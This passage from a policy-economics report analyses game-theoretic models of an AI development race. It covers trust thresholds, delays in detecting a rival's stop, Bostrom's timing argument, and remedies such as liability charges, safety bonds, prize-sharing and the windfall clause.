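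The essay also says that the crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. This is correct, because nobody loses a race to a rival that has stopped. But the harm from losing affects how much trust a player needs. Suppose a player loses 10 by coming second to a safe rival, as a state might if it expects the winner to dominate it. With a prize of 2 and D = 10, leading is still worth −1.4, so the game is still a stag hunt, but following is now worth −10 and the belief threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.14.

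Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of such a state. The United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A state that cares above all about its own survival rates these two outcomes as equally bad, so it deploys. The belief threshold is the 10% risk of losing control, however bad the two outcomes are. Katzke and Futerman still call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because each state would prefer not to build if it were confident that the other would not. They suggest that one state could provide this confidence by committing to restraint on condition that the other does the same.

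*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, allows for unequal rivals. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are close to parity and the harm from losing control is not too great, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. Greater harm produces a trust game, and very great harm makes each state pause whatever the other does. In another, lopsided case, the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it. The leading state may still win after pausing, with a safer system, so its restraint can reduce the danger even if its rival races, unlike in Tan's model.

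Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited today, but they expect it to grow as people come to see more danger. Their evidence includes statements by researchers and opinion polls. The belief threshold depends on how governments rate the danger, and public opinion is only an indirect sign of that.

The value of q is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) disputes that a race to superintelligence is inevitable and finds that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea. But Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a unilateral moratorium, points to the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. A rival state could reasonably raise its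 estimate of q because of this plan, even though it is a company's plan and not a government's decision to deploy.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" in January 2026 when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone to pause, but would then break the pause itself. Hassabis's answer therefore fits a stag hunt better, although advocating a pause is much easier than keeping to one.

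### How a later race undoes earlier restraint

A stag hunt can turn into a different game as time passes. In the dated example for Tan's model, with D = 10, the game is a stag hunt from date 4.8, the preemption threshold, to date 10.0, when the leader breaks even. After that, a player would rather deploy than wait forever, even if its rival never moved. Both players can foresee this, which affects what they do earlier.

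Suppose the two players agree to wait until date 15 and then let chance decide who deploys. The leader will get 12.4 and the follower −2.2, so each player's expected payoff is about 5.1. But leading is already worth 5.1 at date 12.6, so from then on each player would rather break the agreement. If both expect deployment at date 12.6, each player's expected payoff is only 1.1, and leading is worth more than that from date 10.7. If both expect deployment at date 10.7, leading is worthwhile from date 9.2. The deployment date keeps moving earlier, in shorter and shorter steps, until date 4.8, where leading and following are both worth about −6.2.

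These figures are undiscounted. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the two outcomes would be worth 1.1 and −3.8, and the agreement would unravel in much the same way. The joint late adoption that Fudenberg and Tirole found cannot prevent this. In their model the follower eventually adopts too, so at some point leading is worth no more than moving together. In Tan's model the follower never gets to move, so the gap between the payoffs from leading and following never closes.

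Players who do not look ahead to the later race could still wait for a while. The next table gives their belief thresholds, assuming that joint waiting is worth zero.

| Date | Belief threshold, D = 10 | Belief threshold, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 95% |
| 8 | 62% | 81% |
| 9 | 36% | 68% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |

The players need more trust each year to hold back, because the system becomes safer and the prize grows. Doubling D slows this but does not stop it. Even if D were 1,000, leading would break even at about date 23.4, and the players could reason backwards from there to date 4.8.

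The argument depends on such a date, however. If D were above 3, the prize stayed at 2 and the chance of safety stayed at 0.8, leading would never be worth more than waiting. The players would have no later race to fear, and they could hold back permanently if they trusted each other. The race in *Racing to Ruin* can stop for a similar reason, since the danger there does not fall as the technology advances.

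### What a lead is worth

Unravelling also requires that the rival can deploy as soon as a player hesitates. Suppose instead that the rival needs a further time Δ. A player at date t then chooses between leading now and, at worst, coming second at t + Δ. The difference between these payoffs is

p(t)V(t) − I − D[p(t + Δ) − p(t)]

The disaster affects the comparison again because the two deployments would happen at different dates, and the later one would be safer. If Δ is one year, the earliest date at which leading immediately is better than coming second a year later is 6.0 for D = 10, 6.9 for D = 20 and 9.9 for D = 100. If Δ is zero, that date is 4.8 for all three values of D.

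A player with a lead can do better than coming second by waiting until its rival is almost ready and then deploying. It keeps the prize, and the wait makes the system safer. Until then it can decide as if it had no rival. Tan describes this interval in words, as a period in which the leader has an effective monopoly and goes back to weighing profit against loss.

The larger D is, the longer the leader would like to wait. At a discount rate of 25% a year, a player with no rival would deploy at about date 17.7 if D were 10 and at 23.2 if D were 100. The discount rate has to exceed the growth rate of the prize, or waiting longer would always be better. But if a rival will be ready at date 8 and is sure to deploy, the leader has to deploy just before then, whatever the size of D. The lead has reduced the chance of ruin from 62% to 45%, and after that the disaster again cancels out of the leader's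 decision.

### What waiting costs

Zero may be too high a value for joint waiting, because everyone goes without the benefits of a safe system until someone deploys. One can add to Tan's payoffs a benefit B, such as a cure for a disease, that both players receive if the deployment is safe. Like D, B cancels when leading is compared with following, so the preemption threshold does not change. But B makes deployment more attractive relative to waiting. With a prize of 2 and D = 10, a benefit of 1 lowers the belief threshold from 0.70 to 0.50. If the benefit exceeds 1.75, leading beats waiting whatever the rival does.

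Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the benefits of superintelligence could justify very high risks. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching at once with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they would have about 1,400 if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the risk that everyone dies, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. This limit depends heavily on how much life the technology adds, and would be 33% if it added only 20 years (author's calculation from Bostrom's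 formula).

People can also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Each year of delay then saves some people from a failed launch but lets others die of ordinary causes. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1 in 1,400 and r is the speed at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this is about 19%. If it halves every year, it is about 3%, because a short wait then buys a lot of safety (author's calculation from Bostrom's formula). With the future discounted at 3% a year and the risk falling by 10% a year, the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting 11.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, 2.6 years if it starts at 20%, and not at all if it starts at 5%.

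This argument does not support a race of Tan's kind. In the dated example, players deploy at date 4.8 with a 62% chance of ruin. That risk would be acceptable under Bostrom's first rule if the only alternative were never to launch. But without discounting, the timing rule would delay deployment until about date 16.4, when the risk has fallen to 19%. That is later than even the planner's threshold of 11.7.

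Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to reach that capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. One relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. In the dated example, using up a three-month lead at date 4.8 would lower the chance of ruin by less than two percentage points, though the reduction would be larger if safety improved as fast at that stage as Bostrom expects.

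The main reply to Bostrom is that the calculation leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. Haggstrom makes this objection in *Full speed ahead!* and also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks a launch should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom does not discuss consent.

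Bostrom acknowledges the first limitation, leaves future generations to later work, and says that the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. But the limitation matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay of some years would prevent only a small part of them. Counting future lives therefore raises D much more than B. Bostrom notes that he found in a 2003 paper that even very long delays can be best from this point of view if they reduce the risk of extinction.

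The objection about preferences is also strong. Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of people who die. The first rule would then approve a launch certain to kill 96% of the population if the survivors could expect to live 1,400 years (author's inference), and few people would agree to that.

The outcome of a race, though, depends on how the players themselves value waiting, whether or not they are right. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch. An ageing leader who hoped to benefit personally might therefore be less willing to wait than the public would like.

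### When each conclusion follows

The table shows the conditions under which a larger shared disaster delays deployment, assuming that the leader takes the whole prize and that the systems are equally safe at any given date.

| Condition | When somebody deploys | Effect of a larger disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Leading will one day beat waiting for ever, and either player can deploy at once | At the preemption threshold | None |
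| Leading will never beat waiting for ever | Possibly never, if each player thinks the other unlikely enough to deploy | Players can tolerate more suspicion, but a race remains possible |
| One player has a lead, and its rival will deploy when ready | When the rival is ready, or at the leader's own best date if that is earlier | Makes the leader willing to wait longer, but only until the rival is ready |

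Tan's conclusion depends on the first condition, which holds in Tan's model because the chance of safety approaches certainty as research continues, so a large enough prize eventually justifies risking any finite disaster. The case for a lasting moratorium is strongest under the second condition, where some danger always remains or the prize never grows large enough to outweigh it. People who are pessimistic about making superintelligence safe therefore have more reason to expect a moratorium to last, provided that governments share their pessimism. Anyone who expects safety research to succeed has to explain what would keep two rivals waiting in the years just before it does.

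## What rivals can see and whether they trust each other

Even if two rivals would both rather wait, each needs to know that the other is waiting. The upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* assumes that each firm sees at once when its rival stops and is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then drop both assumptions. In their main example, a delay in seeing the rival stop does little harm if the firms trust each other, but doubt about whether the rival is rational can make a race to disaster the only equilibrium.

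### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news arrives with a constant probability per unit of time, the detection rate, so a rate of 0.2 means an average delay of 5 units of time. Until the news arrives, the firm cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. When it arrives, the firm learns that its rival has stopped, but not when.

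In the example, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 while the firm advances and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 while its rival advances. The hazard rate is 1 while either firm advances, and the discount rate is 0.1. Because the hazard rate exceeds 0.5, both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Each would then be worth 10 times its current profit.

If both race forever, their profits grow at 0.25 until the disaster, and each business is worth 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.25), or 1.18. A firm that stops first takes a risk. Until its rival notices, its own profit shrinks and the danger continues. If the rival never noticed, the business would be worth 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25), or 0.74. A rival that does notice stops too. With a detection rate of ω, stopping first is therefore worth

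0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

Here 9.26 is what the firm gains if its rival also stops, and the fraction accounts for the chance that the news comes too late. The table compares this value with 1.18, the value of racing (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

| Average delay before the rival notices | Value of stopping first | Better than racing forever? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | No |
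| 15 | 1.18 | Equal |
| 5 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 1 | 4.68 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | Yes |

The critical detection rate is 1/15. Below it, a firm gains nothing by stopping if its rival will keep racing until it detects the stop, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow detection doesn't make disaster inevitable. Above the critical rate, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

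This condition is easy to meet. When the average delay is 15, the rival has only a one in sixteen chance of noticing before the disaster (author's calculation). Stopping first is still as good as racing, because racing ends in ruin and a safe business is worth more than eight times as much.

In general, the critical rate is rα/(λ − α + β), where r is the discount rate, λ the hazard rate, α the growth in profit from a firm's own progress and β the loss from its rival's. With a higher hazard rate, slower detection is enough. If the hazard rate were 2, the firms could tolerate an average delay of 35. A higher discount rate requires faster detection, and at a rate of 1 the average delay would have to be below 1.5 (author's calculation).

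Even with fast detection, the firms may go too far, because each would like to stop second and gain a lead by advancing for a while after its rival has stopped. The end of the race then becomes a war of attrition, in which each player holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

A firm gains little by holding out when detection is fast. In the example, stopping second instead of first is worth roughly 7.5 times the average detection delay, because the firm that stops second can extend its lead only until it learns that its rival has stopped. Each firm loses about 7.5 per unit of time while both race, so over one average delay it loses about as much as it would gain by stopping second (author's calculation from the paper's approximations). A firm will therefore not hold out for long, and halving the delay halves the time for which holding out makes sense.

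Fudenberg and Koh prove that the expected overshoot beyond the full-information bound shrinks in proportion to the average delay once detection is fast enough. The proof requires that a racing rival always reduces a firm's profits by at least some minimum amount and that the hazard stays below some ceiling. The guarantee is loose. In the example, it applies only to average delays below about 0.05, and at 0.001 it still allows an expected overshoot of about fifteen times the delay (author's calculation).

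### When the rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh change the same example slightly so that each firm may be a "crazy type" that races whatever it learns. They measure trust by the odds that a firm is rational, which is the probability that it is rational divided by the probability that it isn't, so odds of 0.09 correspond to a probability of about 8%.

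One rational firm can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears, or both can stop at an agreed moment without waiting to hear that the other has stopped. Stopping together avoids the delay, but it tempts each firm to keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival stopped, which protects it against a rival that never will.

The table gives the value of each course of action when the odds are 0.09. The last two values assume that a rational rival stops at the agreed moment (author's calculation from the paper's formulas).

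| | Detection rate 0.3 | Detection rate 0.6 | Detection rate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Stop at the agreed moment | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| **What rational firms do in equilibrium** | Stop together or race forever | Race forever | One can stop first and the other follow |

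At a detection rate of 0.3, confirmation takes so long that a firm does better by stopping at the agreed moment. The agreement holds, although racing forever is also an equilibrium.

Once the detection rate passes about 0.43, confirmation that the rival has stopped comes quickly enough that each firm would rather wait for it than stop first. If both wait, neither stops, and stopping first is still a bad gamble because the rival is probably not rational and news of a stop travels too slowly. Every equilibrium above this rate is therefore a race to disaster, even if both firms are rational and would prefer to stop.

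Stopping first becomes worthwhile at a rate of about 1.79. The firms then coordinate again, but now one stops alone and the other follows when it learns of this. At these odds, better monitoring does harm if it shortens the average delay from 3.3 to 1.7, but helps if it shortens the delay to 0.33.

The same comparisons divide levels of trust into three zones. At a detection rate of 0.3, rational firms race forever in every equilibrium if each gives its rival less than about a 7% chance of being rational. Between 7% and about 26%, they may stop together or race. Above 26%, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects a rational rival to hold out. In this zone, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the threshold odds of rationality to the actual odds. This limit is weak just above the threshold. At a detection rate of 3, where the threshold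 odds are 0.073, it is 66% for odds of 0.09 and 0.5% for even odds (author's calculation).

The firms in this example need very little trust to stop first because the danger is so high. With immediate detection, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival has at least a 4.7% chance of being rational. If the hazard rate were 0.55, barely above the level at which the firms want to stop, that chance would have to be almost 16% (author's calculation). Greater danger also lowers the belief thresholds in Tan's model.

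Low trust is also a sign of a more basic problem if it is justified. When each firm has an 8% chance of being rational, both are rational in only 0.7% of cases. In all the others at least one firm races until the disaster, however well the rational ones coordinate (author's calculation). Better coordination at such odds saves only those firms that have misjudged each other. (The example's discount rate is also lower than the condition that Fudenberg and Koh state for this part of the model. The payoffs in the table are finite anyway, because the hazard exceeds the growth in profits.)

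### Progress hidden inside a company

Firms that agree to pace their development may be slow to see that a rival has sped up, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* firms are slow to see that a rival has stopped.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes the case where a new capability stays inside the firm for a fixed time L before deployment. During that time the rival cannot see it, and it creates neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks the agreement can therefore race for a time L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of L(1 − g), where g is again the speed at which safety advances. The rival responds by racing too, but it can never catch up.

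Fudenberg and Koh compare the value of this deviation with the value of pacing. Take the parameters from the earlier pacing example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, and let the hazard be a constant 0.9 whenever deployed capability exceeds the safety threshold. Pacing is worth 0.400, and breaking the agreement is worth

0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, the value is 0.345, as before. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.400 when L is about 0.61. With any longer lag, each firm would break the agreement. The next table gives the longest lag at which pacing survives for other hazard rates (author's calculation from the paper's formula).

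| Hazard rate above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, but we can compare the lag with how long a race would last. At a hazard rate of 0.9, disaster comes after an average of 1.11 units of racing, so the longest tolerable lag is a little over half of that.

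The lag makes no difference when the hazard rate is 1 or more. At or above this rate, the upper cutoff from the pacing model, firms keep pacing without a threat of retaliation, so they don't need to monitor each other. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, pacing fails even without a lag.

Monitoring therefore matters most for moderate dangers. Shorter lags allow firms to keep an agreement, but they do not lead firms to make one, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

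These results use Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by changing its plan at the outset. This is weaker than subgame perfection because it allows threats that a firm would not carry out. For moderate hazards, though, Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat to race is credible, because a firm that detects a violation does best by racing, whatever else its rival may be hiding. Their results do not cover a hazard that starts moderate and later rises above the upper cutoff.

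In this model, firms can benefit from giving up their secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company and follow its internal research, and give the evaluation organisation METR as an example. If the hazard rate is 0.8 and capabilities stay hidden for 0.5 units of time, no agreement to pace can last. An evaluator who reported capabilities after 0.3 units would make a lasting agreement possible.

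The evaluators would have to report to the rival, or at least publicly, and the rival would have to believe them. The model has no crazy types, so it cannot show whether faster reports might also harm coordination, as they do at some levels of trust in *Racing to Ruin*.

### Verification and the final sprint

Tan is less optimistic about transparency. Tan thinks much of the urgency in a race comes from not knowing how close the rival is. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is far from deploying, the leader can put safety first. But Tan expects this calm to end when the lagging state sees its rival approaching deployment. The lagging state may then rush out an unsafe system in self-defence.

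This part of Tan's argument is informal. In the formal model, both players know all the payoffs and either can deploy at any time, so monitoring would reveal nothing. A small extension of the dated example used for Tan's model gives the argument some structure. The calculations in the rest of this discussion are this report's own and use Tan's payoffs without discounting.

Suppose that one player can already deploy, and that its rival will become able to at an unknown time and then deploy at once. The leader thinks that this has a hazard rate of 1 a year. It should keep waiting as long as

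L′(t) > 1 × (L(t) − F(t))

The left-hand side is what the leader gains by waiting a little longer, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from being beaten. With D = 10, the leader waits until about date 7.1, when the chance of ruin is 49%.

Suppose that inspectors visit at date 6. If they find that the rival cannot deploy before date 9, the leader waits until just before then, and the chance of ruin falls to 41%. If they find that the rival is ready, the leader deploys immediately, with a 55% chance of ruin. Verification can therefore delay deployment or trigger it, depending on the rival's readiness.

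The size of the disaster matters in this version if there are no inspectors. With D = 100, the leader waits until about date 10.9 instead of 7.1. Waiting is certain to make its system safer but only risks losing the prize, so the size of the disaster does not cancel out of its decision. It cancels out again once the leader knows that its rival is ready to deploy.

The sprint by the lagging state is harder to derive from Tan's payoffs. Suppose that its rushed system would be safe with a probability of 0.5 and its rival's finished system with a probability of 0.8. If the follower gets no share of the prize, deploying first is better than following only when the prize exceeds

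(1 + 0.3D)/0.5

This value is 8 when D = 10 and 14 when D = 20, so a larger disaster discourages the sprint, just as it discourages any deployment by the less safe player.

Tan writes that the lagging state fears a total loss of hegemony, but the state's payoff in the model is zero when its rival deploys safely. The calculation changes if losing to a safe rival is as bad as ruin. The state then loses D whenever it fails to win safely, and it does better by rushing whenever 0.5(V + D) is more than the cost of 1. With D = 10 this holds for any prize, and a larger D makes rushing more attractive as long as defeat remains as bad as ruin. Tan's prediction of a sprint thus depends on how the lagging state ranks defeat against a disaster that would also destroy its rival.

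A full model would need a separate date when each player can first deploy, and a rule for how quickly and accurately each learns the other's date. It would also need to specify how dangerous a rushed system is, how much a player loses by being defeated, and what each player gains while nobody deploys. The leader would also foresee the sprint. It might deploy before the other state could rush, which would shorten the calm period, or it might offer that state enough to make rushing unnecessary. For this reason, Tan proposes combining verification with sharing the prize.

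### Private progress and private warnings

Economists have some formal results on secrecy in ordinary races, where the loser does not share in any disaster. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies competitors whose private information changes over time, such as firms that improve an invention in secret before patenting it. Each competitor has to keep revising its beliefs about how far the other has come.

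Hopenhayn and Squintani find a class of equilibria in which the race lasts longer on average than it would if progress were public. Secrecy therefore delays the disclosure of inventions. In some cases, the race is still shorter than the competitors would choose if they could collude.

*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models firms that do not know whether they have a competitor. Two potential rivals enter at random, secret times, and each reveals its presence only by moving, which ends the game. Competition intensifies and eases at different times, and private information tends to preserve some of the value that a race would otherwise destroy.

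Both results support the more worrying half of Tan's argument, that two developers have more reason to hurry when each can see that the other is ready than when each can only guess. This does not contradict the case for embedded evaluators in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because in that setting a rival has time to respond to a lead.

Firms' knowledge of the danger may matter as much as their knowledge of each other's progress. *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms that compete to be first to invest in the same risky project, where each firm receives its own evidence about whether the project is good.

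If the evidence is private, the first firm to invest has reason to worry that its rival held back because it found a problem. This is a winner's curse, in which winning is a sign that the firm has been too optimistic. Firms compensate by collecting more evidence before they invest, so the more likely signals are to be private, the later they invest.

A simple example shows how much a rival's inaction can reveal (author's calculation). Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and each firm's private test detects an unsafe technology half the time and never raises a false alarm. A firm whose own test is clean puts the risk at 11%. If it learns that its rival's test was also clean, the risk falls to 6%, and it has less reason to hold back. But if it knows that its rival would already have deployed after a clean test, and the rival hasn't deployed, it can be certain that the technology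 is unsafe.

Public test results would prevent the worst mistake here, since nobody would deploy after either firm had found a fault. They would also remove a reason for caution when both tests are clean, even though a 6% risk of catastrophe might be far too high.

Bobtcheff and colleagues find that disclosing signals makes no difference to welfare when firms are alike and the winner takes everything, because competition uses up the whole value of the prize either way. When disclosure varies across firms, welfare is highest if it varies as much as possible. A policy that pushes all firms towards more disclosure can therefore backfire, especially when competition is severe. If firms choose their own disclosure policies, a moderate subsidy works best because it leads them to choose different ones.

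These welfare results do not apply directly to a shared catastrophe. A firm that finds a fault in an ordinary project can stay out and let its rival take the loss. If the disaster would hit both, the firm also wants to stop its rival, so unlike an ordinary competitor, it has a reason to share the bad news. But a firm that has found no fault could gain by issuing the same warning, because the warning would hold the rival back while the firm prepared to deploy. The rival would therefore have good reason to ignore the warning unless it could check the firm's test itself.

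## Changing who pays and who gains

Players in Tan's model deploy too early because the leader takes nearly the whole prize and pays nobody for the harm its deployment causes. Tan proposes charging a leader whose system is unsafe and giving the follower part of the prize.

The tests of these remedies use a deployment cost of 1, a 0.8 chance of safety and a loss of 10 for each player in a disaster. Without any remedy, the preemption threshold is 1.25, the leader breaks even at 3.75, and the two players together break even at 6.25, the planner's threshold. (The tests are the author's own. They put numbers into Tan's formulas, or into those of another paper where the text names one.)

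### A charge on the leader

Suppose an authority collects an amount X from the leader if the deployment fails. This lowers the leader's expected payoff by (1 − p)X and leaves the follower's unchanged, so the charge does not cancel. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the preemption threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − p)X) / p

The planner's threshold is the same expression with 2D in place of X, so a charge of 2D makes the two thresholds equal. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

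| Charge if the deployment fails | Preemption threshold | Leader's break-even, charge included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

A charge of 20 raises the preemption threshold to 6.25. In the example with dates, the same charge would delay the first deployment from year 4.8 to year 11.7 and cut the chance of ruin from 62% to 31%.

The charge shifts the suicide region but doesn't eliminate it. It raises the leader's break-even point by as much as it raises the preemption threshold, so the gap between them stays at 2.5. At a prize of 7, leading is worth −1.4 and following −2, the same as at a prize of 2 without the charge. Each player would still prefer that nobody deployed, and would still deploy if it were sure that its rival was about to. Tan misses this and concludes that the charge eliminates the region, because the proof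 compares the new preemption threshold only with the planner's.

The charge eliminates the joint harm to the two players. Above 6.25, they gain jointly from deployment apart from the charge, and the leader loses only because it expects to pay the authority. But the players' own fear of disaster still does not affect when they deploy. If D were 20 and the charge stayed at 20, they would still deploy at 6.25, although the planner's threshold would be 11.25. The authority therefore has to estimate D correctly.

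If the leader paid the follower instead of the authority, a charge of 10 would be enough, because each unit would make leading worse and following better. All three thresholds would then equal 6.25. The payment would cover the follower's loss in full, so a player that stayed out would again be safe from its rival's failure, as in an ordinary race. Courts award damages on much the same principle, which requires that the victim survive to receive them.

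### A bond that the leader is certain to lose

Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral of 2D if D is the cost of global ruin, and considers the rule a practical target mainly for survivable disasters. Smaller charges still help, because each unit charged raises the preemption threshold by 0.25.

The collateral could be much smaller than 2D, however, because Tan's text and equation describe different arrangements. In the text, the leader posts a bond before deployment and forfeits it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the deployment fails. In the equation, the leader loses the bond only if the deployment fails, which has a probability of 20%. A certain loss of 4 equals the expected loss from a 20% chance of losing 20, so the bond in the text needs to be only 4, or 2(1 − p)D in general.

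A certain forfeit also works better against overconfidence than a charge on failure. Suppose a player puts its own chance of safety at 0.95 and its rival's at 0.8. It thinks it will probably never pay the charge, so even with a charge of 20 it would deploy for a prize as small as 0.53. With a certain forfeit of 4, it would deploy only for a prize of at least 3.68.

This arrangement relies heavily on the certificate, because a player that has one loses nothing by deploying. If certifiers approved systems with a 95% chance of being safe, players would deploy them at a prize of 1.05, while the planner would wait for a prize of 2.11. The standard therefore has to reflect the size of the disaster. At a prize of 3, deployment benefits the two players together only if the chance of failure is below about 9%. Certifiers would have to estimate the chance of failure for systems that, as Choi and colleagues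 point out, even their developers understand poorly.

### Raising and collecting the money

Tan suggests putting the capital in escrow, or in the separate legal entity used for a catastrophe bond, so that developers cannot reach it. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors provide the capital and lose it if the disaster happens. A developer that raised its 20 this way would pay the investors a premium instead of risking its own money. A fair premium would be 4, which would deter the developer as much as the certain forfeit if the investors could judge the risk. But investors have no financial reason to charge for a disaster that would kill them, so the premium would reflect only the failures they expected to survive.

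The charge has the same weakness, because a developer has no reason to care about money it would lose in an extinction. If people survived only a quarter of failures, the charge would have to be 80 instead of 20. If every failure killed everyone, no charge on failure would work.

Tan offers two replies. The first is that the leader forfeits the bond at deployment, so nobody has to collect it after a catastrophe. The second is that the leader faces Knightian uncertainty. It cannot attach reliable probabilities to the outcomes, so it cannot dismiss the charge on the grounds that a failure would be fatal. This second reply goes beyond the model, in which players know the chance of failure. It is also incomplete, since a developer that may not survive to miss the money has less reason to fear the charge than one that is sure to survive. The first reply is stronger, because even if every failure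 were fatal, the leader would still feel the loss of its bond whenever the deployment succeeded. A bond of 5 would therefore deter as much as a bond of 4 whose loss the leader felt in every outcome.

Tan assumes that a state with a safe AGI would dominate its rival completely. A state that powerful could probably take its bond back, so the bond deters only a leader that expects to remain subject to the law after it wins.

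Tan also concedes that a leader might accept the forfeit in exchange for dominance. This concern is serious if second place is worse than the basic payoffs assume. If a player loses 10 when its rival deploys safely, the gain from going first is larger and the joint benefit smaller, so the charge needed to delay deployment to the planner's threshold rises from 20 to 100, and the certain forfeit rises from 4 to 20.

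Two sovereign states have no common authority to collect such a charge, but one state could charge its own developers. If it imposed the charge of 20 alone, its preemption threshold would be 6.25 and its rival's 1.25. As with Steg's unequal firms, the rival would wait until just before the charged state became a threat at 6.25, and then deploy. A one-sided charge could delay the race, but the state that imposed it would lose it. The delay would also depend on the rival believing that the state would enforce the charge in a crisis.

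### Giving the follower a share

Tan's other remedy is to increase S, the follower's share of the prize. Setting the preemption threshold equal to the planner's gives

S = (1 − p)D / (I + 2(1 − p)D)

which is 2/5, or 0.4, with the numbers above. The planner's threshold is 6.25 throughout the next table, because sharing does not change the total.

| Follower's share | Preemption threshold | Leader's break-even |
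|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.45 | 12.50 | 6.82 |
| 0.5 | None | 7.50 |

All three thresholds meet at a prize of 6.25 when the follower's share is 0.4. The prize then has an expected value of 5. The follower gets 2, which just covers its expected loss from the disaster, and the leader keeps 3, which covers the same expected loss plus the deployment cost of 1. Leading and following are both worth zero, and so is their sum. The 2D charge left a gap because it made leading worse without making following better.

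Tan recommends combining the two remedies. If the follower gets a fifth of the prize, the charge needed to reach the planner's threshold falls from 20 to 10.

Small errors in the share can have large effects on the preemption threshold, though. The first 20 percentage points raise the threshold by less than 1, the next 20 raise it by more than 4, and another five double it. At a share of 0.5 or more, nobody wants to bear the cost of going first. With equal shares and a prize of 20, for example, leading is worth 5 and following 6, so each player wants the other to bear the cost of deploying. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms reach a similar impasse when each hopes to learn from the other's release.

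Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because the harm from delay is finite and recoverable, while the harm from ruin is not. A margin is reasonable when nobody knows D, but the harm from delay is not fully recoverable if, as Bostrom argues, people die who could have been saved.

If the players split the deployment cost as well as the prize equally, each gets half of the joint payoff, whoever deploys. Neither has a reason to race or hang back, and both want to deploy when the planner would. They also do not need to set the share precisely, because an equal split does not depend on D, whereas Tan's share rises from 0.4 to 0.44 if D doubles. In effect, the two projects merge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some conditions, along with regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer.

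### The windfall clause

Tan cites a proposal for a legal form of prize-sharing from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). An AI firm would sign a binding promise to donate part of its profits if they became extremely large, for instance more than 1% of the world's economic output. In an illustrative schedule, the firm gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A firm that earned 5 trillion dollars in 2060, just under 2% of projected world output, would give away about 488 billion.

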